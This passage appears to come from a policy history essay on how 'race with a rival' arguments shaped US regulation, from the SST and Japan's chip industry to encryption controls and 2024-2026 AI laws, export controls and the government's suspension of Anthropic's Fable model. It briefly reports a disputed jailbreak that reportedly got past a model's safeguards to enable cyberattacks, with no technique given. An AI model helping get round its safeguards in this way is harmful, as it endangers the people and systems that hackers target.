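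This measure fits the race argument for deregulation better than any other taken against Japan. Supporters said that Japanese companies cooperated on research while American law discouraged it, and Congress passed the bill with almost no opposition. But even without Japan, the Reagan administration favored weaker antitrust enforcement and companies would have liked lower damages. The act was also narrow. It kept price-fixing illegal and did not change companies' duties to their workers and customers.

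### The chip agreement and its victims

Chip makers had formed the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977 and asked Washington for help. Their industry was moderately large, with 184,000 workers in 1989, and two-thirds of its jobs were in California, Arizona, Texas and New York. Both of California's senators championed the chip makers' cause.

In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop *dumping* chips, meaning selling them abroad at unfairly low prices, and to help foreign companies get 20 percent of its own chip market within five years. In March 1987, President Reagan decided that Japan had broken its promise and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Irwin (1996) explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that once the agreement existed, even agencies that had opposed it wanted to enforce it because the government's credibility was at stake.

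The agreement was meant to help the United States catch up, but some of its worst effects were on Americans. DRAM prices soared in 1988 as demand for computers recovered. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that Japanese companies made about 90 percent of memory chips, so they got most of the extra profit from the price floor. The floor also did not apply inside Japan, which let Japanese computer makers buy chips more cheaply than their American competitors.

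IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project in 1989 to oppose the agreement. In 1991 they got the antidumping rules removed, but the sales target remained. Foreign companies reached 20.2 percent of the Japanese market at the end of 1992, although their share then fluctuated.

Sematech began with 14 American companies and about $100 million a year from the Defense Department. It is hard to show that it saved the industry, though people often credit it with doing so. Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about $300 million in all. This suggests they shared work they would otherwise have duplicated, which is useful but does not obviously require a subsidy.

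The Exon-Florio amendment let the president block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. Its supporters were partly reacting to a plan by Fujitsu, a Japanese computer company, to buy the California chip maker Fairchild. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, so they were clearly not objecting to foreign ownership alone. Exon-Florio restricted foreign buyers, whereas the antitrust law, another response to the race with Japan, loosened the rules for American companies that wanted to work together.

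### Why the alarm over Japan ended

By the early 1990s, Japan seemed much less threatening. Its stock market lost more than 60 percent of its value between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and years of slow growth followed. The Fifth Generation project ended without coming close to dominating computing. Theories of public attention emphasize boredom and competition from other news, which may have helped the fear fade, but Japan's slump would probably have been enough on its own.

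American chip companies also recovered, and by 1993 they were again selling more worldwide than Japanese companies. The causes are hard to separate. Intel had moved from memory chips to microprocessors just before the personal-computer boom, and South Korean companies took much of the memory market from Japan. The sales target and Sematech may have helped too. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* (Johnson, 1996) rejected the Clinton administration's claim that the agreement had helped save the chip industry, and argued that it had nearly destroyed American computer makers. Both claims look exaggerated, since computer makers and chip companies had grown enormously by then.

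The laws that lasted didn't depend on Japan being ahead. Antitrust relief cost taxpayers nothing and gave companies a reason to defend it. Exon-Florio could apply to buyers from any country. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush became the first president to use it to undo a deal, a purchase by a Chinese state aerospace company. In January 2025 President Biden used the same power to block Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which Trump later allowed with conditions.

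### Encryption

Companies and the security agencies were on opposite sides of the encryption dispute. *Encryption* scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department controlled encryption exports as it did weapons exports, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on what to approve. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits.

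A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. That was a lot for one person's computer but not for an intelligence agency. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to find by trying every possibility. Americans could use longer keys at home, but many companies didn't want to sell two versions of a product, so export limits weakened some domestic software too.

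In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with a strong method the NSA had designed, and two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves. Use of the chip would be voluntary.

Civil-liberties groups objected to giving the government access to private calls, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy phones that American officials could tap. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, which made it hard for outsiders to trust. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could get around the government's access. The chip checked the information needed for wiretaps with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false ones until the chip accepted one. Hardly anyone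 outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the administration moved on to similar plans for software.

### The commercial case against the controls

Software companies argued, with good evidence, that the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreigners and only stopped Americans from selling it to them. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it spread abroad over the internet. The German company Brokat sold banks software that added strong encryption to the weakened browsers exported from the United States. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

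Estimates of the lost revenue were much weaker. The Computer Systems Policy Project, the group that had fought the chip agreement, warned that the controls would cost American companies as much as $60 billion in revenue by 2000. A National Research Council committee, which Congress had asked to study the subject, found the loss hard to estimate but thought it was at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

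Most of the committee's members had security clearances and heard classified briefings. In their 1996 report, they concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified material, and that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm. This made it harder for officials to say that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets. The committee also argued that encryption protects banks, companies and government systems from spies and criminals, which gave supporters of looser rules a security argument of their own.

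In 1997, different arguments prevailed in different House committees considering a bill to relax the export rules. The Judiciary and Commerce Committees supported looser exports, while the National Security Committee voted to keep the controls and the Intelligence Committee wanted to add restrictions on encryption inside the United States. The conflicting versions never reached the floor, but by 1999 more than 250 of the House's 435 members had cosponsored a new version.

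### The courts and the end of the controls

The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 because officials said he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal judge in California ruled that computer code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision to reconsider the case, then returned the case to the judge after the export rules changed.

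Other judges were less willing to interfere with the export controls. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and in 1996 a judge in Washington sided with the government. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that code was protected speech, but did not strike down the controls. So the court cases put pressure on the administration without forcing it to change its policy.

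The administration loosened the export limits in stages. In late 1996 it moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, showed how weak those keys were by building a machine for under $250,000 that took 56 hours to find one. In September 1999 the White House dropped most of the remaining limits. The rules of January 2000 let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time government review.

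Competition was probably the argument that contributed most to this result, because it brought in large companies and members of Congress who might not have acted for privacy alone. Other factors also contributed. The technology was already spreading, online shopping needed secure payments, and Vice President Gore wanted the technology industry's support for his presidential campaign. The administration might also have kept the controls longer if they had worked better.

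Police officials had warned that strong encryption would make wiretaps useless. In 2000 American courts reported 22 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, but it did not stop them from understanding the conversations in any of those cases. These figures exclude intelligence work abroad and are a poor guide to later years, when encryption became much more common. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had spent years looking for ways around encryption, including by weakening technical standards.

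### Why the race argument won or lost

| | SST | Japan | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people wanted because of foreign competition | A subsidized airliner | Subsidies, trade protection and looser antitrust rules | Looser export rules |
| Organized opponents | Anti-noise and environmental groups, economists | Computer makers, after chip prices rose | The FBI and NSA |
| Cost that voters could notice | Taxes and sonic booms | Dearer computers | Very little |
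| Visible foreign lead | A flying Concorde with few customers | Large market shares | Many products, but no dominant rival |
| Result | Defeat in 1971 | Mostly success, with a partial reversal in 1991 | Success by 2000 |

A visible foreign lead was neither necessary nor sufficient for an industry to get the policy it wanted. Congress canceled the SST even though Concorde had been flying for two years and Boeing had not finished a prototype. The software companies won on encryption although they could not name a foreign company that was beating them. Japan's lead in memory chips helped the chip makers, but it did not save the antidumping rules once American computer companies began paying more for chips because of them.

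Noticeable harm and organized opposition seem to have mattered more, and they usually occurred together. People could hear a sonic boom and imagine it over their own house, which helped Shurcliff recruit members and gave senators a reason to read their letters. The chip agreement raised prices for a few big companies that knew how to lobby. Hardly anyone could tell whether antitrust relief for joint research had harmed them, so few people fought it. The encryption controls had powerful defenders in government agencies, but those agencies were asking citizens to accept less privacy, and a large industry and civil-liberties groups joined in opposing the controls.

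Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the policies were very different. The SST's supporters needed Congress to approve new money every year, while the software companies needed officials to stop enforcing a rule that was already failing. Who asks for help also matters. The chip makers led the trade conflict with Japan, but Bown finds in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* that the government later forced the same industry into an unwanted conflict with China.

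## What the race argument has changed in AI law

Software companies took most of a decade to get rid of the encryption controls. The disputes over AI law are newer, and several are unresolved, but since 2024 politicians and companies have used the race argument often enough for the results to be compared. They have used it against California's safety bill, against state AI laws in general, on both sides of the dispute over chip exports, and against federal review of new models.

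### California's safety bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

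OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill had implications for American competitiveness and national security, which were matters for the federal government. Wiener also appealed to national security in his reply, citing endorsements from former defense officials, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center.

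Most opponents emphasized other objections. Investors said the bill would hurt start-ups. Some researchers thought it would discourage open-weight models, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also publicly opposed it.

The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, which could create a "false sense of security" if a smaller model proved just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. His concern about competition was mostly about keeping the industry in the state. The veto is therefore weak evidence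 that safety rules fail because of fear of China.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement bill. DeepSeek had released R1 since the veto, and alarm about the race was much greater. If alarm had driven Newsom's decisions, he should have been less willing to sign. But the new bill also left out the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed, and Anthropic endorsed it. The race with China did not stop California from passing a law, though the industry's objections helped weaken it.

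### The attempt to ban state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters such as Ted Cruz argued that the United States could not beat China if its companies had to follow 50 sets of rules. The ban would not have replaced the state rules with federal safety rules.

The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is a poor measure of support for the ban, because members were voting mainly on taxes and health care. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against it.

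In the Senate, the ban had to qualify as a budget measure, so Cruz tied it to federal money for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected, and 17 Republican governors joined them. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

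The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. The vote was still a serious defeat for the race argument, given that DeepSeek had released R1 only five months earlier, the president's party controlled both chambers, and most of the industry wanted the ban. But states already had laws on child safety, deepfakes and consumer fraud, and their officials could name the people those laws protected.

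Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, hoping to put preemption into the annual defense act. Trump wrote in November that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race", but negotiators left preemption out of the act.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with these laws unless a court ruled otherwise. The order could make legislators more cautious, but about a week later Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought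 it closer to California's law.

Other states had also kept legislating. Texas passed a law in June 2025 that banned developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate illegally. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. Colorado postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026, but local businesses and the state government were worried about the cost of compliance, which is enough to explain the delay.

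By 2026, members of Congress who wanted to preempt state AI laws were offering federal rules in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. A safety group thought these measures were too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

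In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that went further. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a *duty of care* (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people) and let the federal government block unsafe models. In 2025, supporters of preemption had offered states nothing in return for giving up their rules, but a year later they were offering federal rules that would be stricter in some ways than California's. No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026.

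### Selling chips to China

Everyone in the dispute over chips says that America must win. In 2023, the Commerce Department tightened its 2022 export controls using a measure called *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Most data-center chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a license. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, stayed under the limit at 148 × 16, or about 2,400. Its more powerful H200 scored 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

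The Trump administration changed its mind several times about which of these chips China could have:

| Date | Decision | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce required licenses for the H20 | Stricter |
| May 2025 | Commerce rescinded President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Officials agreed to license the H20, then arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
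| December 2025 | Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government | Looser |
| January 2026 | Commerce began to consider applications to sell the H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers | Stricter |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to many countries, including friendly ones, partly to stop China from getting chips through them. The Commerce Department said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The department promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists some possibilities, from a stricter worldwide licensing system to controls aimed only at places where people smuggle chips.

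Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the H20 decision by saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also said China would not get America's best chips, or even its second or third best. Five months later Trump approved the H200, which scored nearly seven times as high as the H20 and was second only to Nvidia's newest generation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure and said they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the opposite view and in January 2026 compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions.

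The parties in Congress were less divided than the companies. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed the chip bill, which would have made chip makers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators removed it from the 2025 defense act after the White House objected. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, with strong support from both parties, a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales.

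Officials made the race claim throughout, so it cannot explain why the policy changed so often. Trade talks explain more of the changes. China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 controls had been a bargaining chip. Huang had also lobbied Trump in person. The revenue share gave the government another reason to approve sales, unrelated to the race.

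China's response did not fit well with Lutnick's theory that selling it chips would make it dependent on them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, apparently to get them to use domestic chips instead. If a rival is determined to avoid dependence, selling it chips will not create much lasting dependence, though it will still give the rival computing power in the meantime.

### A shorter review of new models

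On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that had required frontier labs to share safety test results with the government. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) says he thought the order threatened to slow innovation and give China the lead. This is one of the few cases of a president using the race argument to remove a binding duty on AI developers. But Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and conservatives also disliked it for other reasons, such as its provisions on discrimination.

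The administration became interested in testing again after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos was so good at finding security holes in software that officials worried about what hackers might do with it. Officials drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release.

Trump postponed signing the draft executive order at the last minute because he worried that it could "get in the way" of competing with China, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the same reason. The version he signed on June 2 allowed the government no more than 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called this limit a "minor win" for the technology industry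 in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the draft, and that companies still had reason to fear a voluntary system would become mandatory.

This is unusually good evidence that the race argument changed a policy. Officials had already written the order, Trump gave China as his reason for delaying it, and the maximum review period then fell by two-thirds. But the review was voluntary in both versions, so the change did not relieve companies of any duty. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* casts doubt on whether the order would change much in practice, because most major developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department.

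Under the signed order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". Companies can help the government choose "trusted partners" to receive these models early. One clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, and another states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

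### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to turn the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice.

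*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon usable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

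Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but a purely technical decision would presumably apply to any model with the same abilities.

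The legal basis was doubtful as well. The department relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its code or weights. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's *object code*, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. It would be odd to be stricter about a model's answers, which reveal less. Mayer Brown adds that the department had long advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls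 already covered it.

Rozenshtein still found the government's authority plausible, at least over the weights and perhaps over answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what changes or assurances had satisfied the government. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 19 days without Fable improved safety.

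People made the race argument against these measures too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restricting the release of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. Rozenshtein made a narrower point, that shutting out foreign employees could deprive American labs of the researchers they need to stay ahead. These concerns did not prevent the withdrawal, but they may have helped end it quickly, since the government reportedly worried about confidence in the American industry.

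### Licensing in practice

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of customers whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a general release.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that these steps added up to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the government's review covers, who has seen the rules, and whether companies may still share new models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Anthropic had British government researchers test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If companies cannot show unreleased models to allies,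 the public loses one of the few independent checks on them.

The August article and the Lawfare analysis have the same author, so they are not two independent opinions. But people with different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order as setting up "involuntary" licensing in practice.

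The description clearly fits Anthropic, which legally needed a license. OpenAI's case is less certain. It waited for approval before the general release, as it would have under a licensing system. But it might have agreed to the limited launch anyway, since cautious releases of models with strong hacking abilities were already common. A clearer test would be whether a company could turn down a request and release its model without punishment. Outsiders may not hear of such a case, because the government has refused to disclose the framework.

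### A one-page accord and a leaked bill

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including oversight by independent boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

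The accord is not regulation, because a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no fine. It could still matter, because it gives employees and journalists a written promise to hold companies to and mentions the possibility of future laws. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The race argument probably contributed to the choice of a voluntary agreement, since Trump was defending the American lead that same week. But he had opposed most AI regulation all along, and six companies can agree on a page of principles much faster than Congress can pass a law.

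The next dispute was over a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

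The proposals of 2026 differ most in who can stop a model and what they have to prove:

| | Federal control over models | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| The June letter to Anthropic | Commerce can demand a license at once, with no published standard | Unaffected |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | No laws aimed at developing models for three years |
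| The Senate draft | Companies have a duty of care, and the government can block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft | A court can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. In June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the letter met none of these criteria. If its account of the jailbreak is accurate, the government would have lost under the October draft. But "imminent" is a difficult standard for AI. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might do no harm for months, until the wrong person used it. A judge could reasonably find that the danger was serious but not imminent, and by the time it became imminent, it might be too late to block the model.

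Overriding state laws would also help Anthropic by leaving it fewer rules to follow, although it had supported California's. Critics could believe the company was sincere about safety and still be wary of letting it write the terms on which the government could stop its products.

### Who had to be persuaded

People who made the race argument did best when one official could decide and badly when they needed many legislators to agree. Trump revoked Biden's testing order, approved exports of the H200 chip and shortened the review period, all without a vote in Congress. But the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, negotiators kept preemption out of the defense act, and legislators in California and New York passed AI safety laws.

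The main reason is probably that this president already agreed with them. A president can also act on the advice of a few people, while a legislator hears from state officials, parents and musicians whom a deregulatory law might hurt. The chip bill is a partial exception, since members of Congress dropped it from the 2025 defense act, but the White House had urged them to.

Only the delay of the June order comes close to showing that the race argument changed someone's mind. In the argument's other successes, the official already disliked the rule or had trade and money to consider, and quite possibly would have made the same decision without mentioning China.

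Trump's officials had said for 17 months that regulation would slow American companies down, yet their June letter took a leading American company's most advanced model, Fable, off the market in an evening. The race argument no longer held them back once they saw Fable as a possible weapon, and they could restrict it without admitting that they had changed their minds about regulation. China then became a reason for restriction, since Chinese hackers might use the model too. The race argument had discouraged Congress and the White House from making general rules for such a case, so officials used an export law written for other purposes.

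### Control without a statute

Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration generally prefers to govern this way, with broad discretion and little ordinary rulemaking. The chip sales also fit this description, since officials decided case by case who could buy and took a share of the revenue under arrangements Congress had not voted on.

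The best argument for governing AI by executive action is speed. Congress had been discussing frontier AI since 2023 without passing a general safety law, while the Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours. If a model could shut down hospitals or power stations, a delay of even a few days might be very harmful. Officials can also act on secret intelligence and correct a mistake quickly. A statute that defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, for example, might be out of date within a year and take several more to amend.

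The Congressional Research Service notes that the review process could find vulnerabilities earlier and help hospitals and utilities repair them before hackers get the same model.

Most of the dangers come from this same flexibility. A company that does not know the standard cannot try to meet it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials intervened after the release and without a consistent rule. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier company could release anything, because no company knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

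Discretion also makes it easy for officials to punish a company for reasons other than the stated one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order against Anthropic and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if the order was issued for its stated reason, other companies could see that a firm on bad terms with the administration had lost its best product overnight. They might respond by making their models safer or by trying to please the president.

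The government's action also creates a less obvious safety problem. It came after a business partner reported a weakness in Fable. If reporting a jailbreak can get a model withdrawn, companies will have a reason to discourage their partners from looking for jailbreaks or to keep the results private. A law could reduce this problem by protecting people who report flaws and giving developers a short time to fix them.

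The Congressional Research Service warns that under voluntary review, the government may miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems gives hackers an attractive target. A new president could also drop the process as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's.

Congress could keep most of the speed and avoid some of these dangers. Conner suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Such a law could let the Commerce Department stop a release immediately but require it to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge within two weeks. Under that law, Fable would still have gone offline on June 12, but Anthropic would have learned the government's full case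 by June 26, five days before it got its model back.
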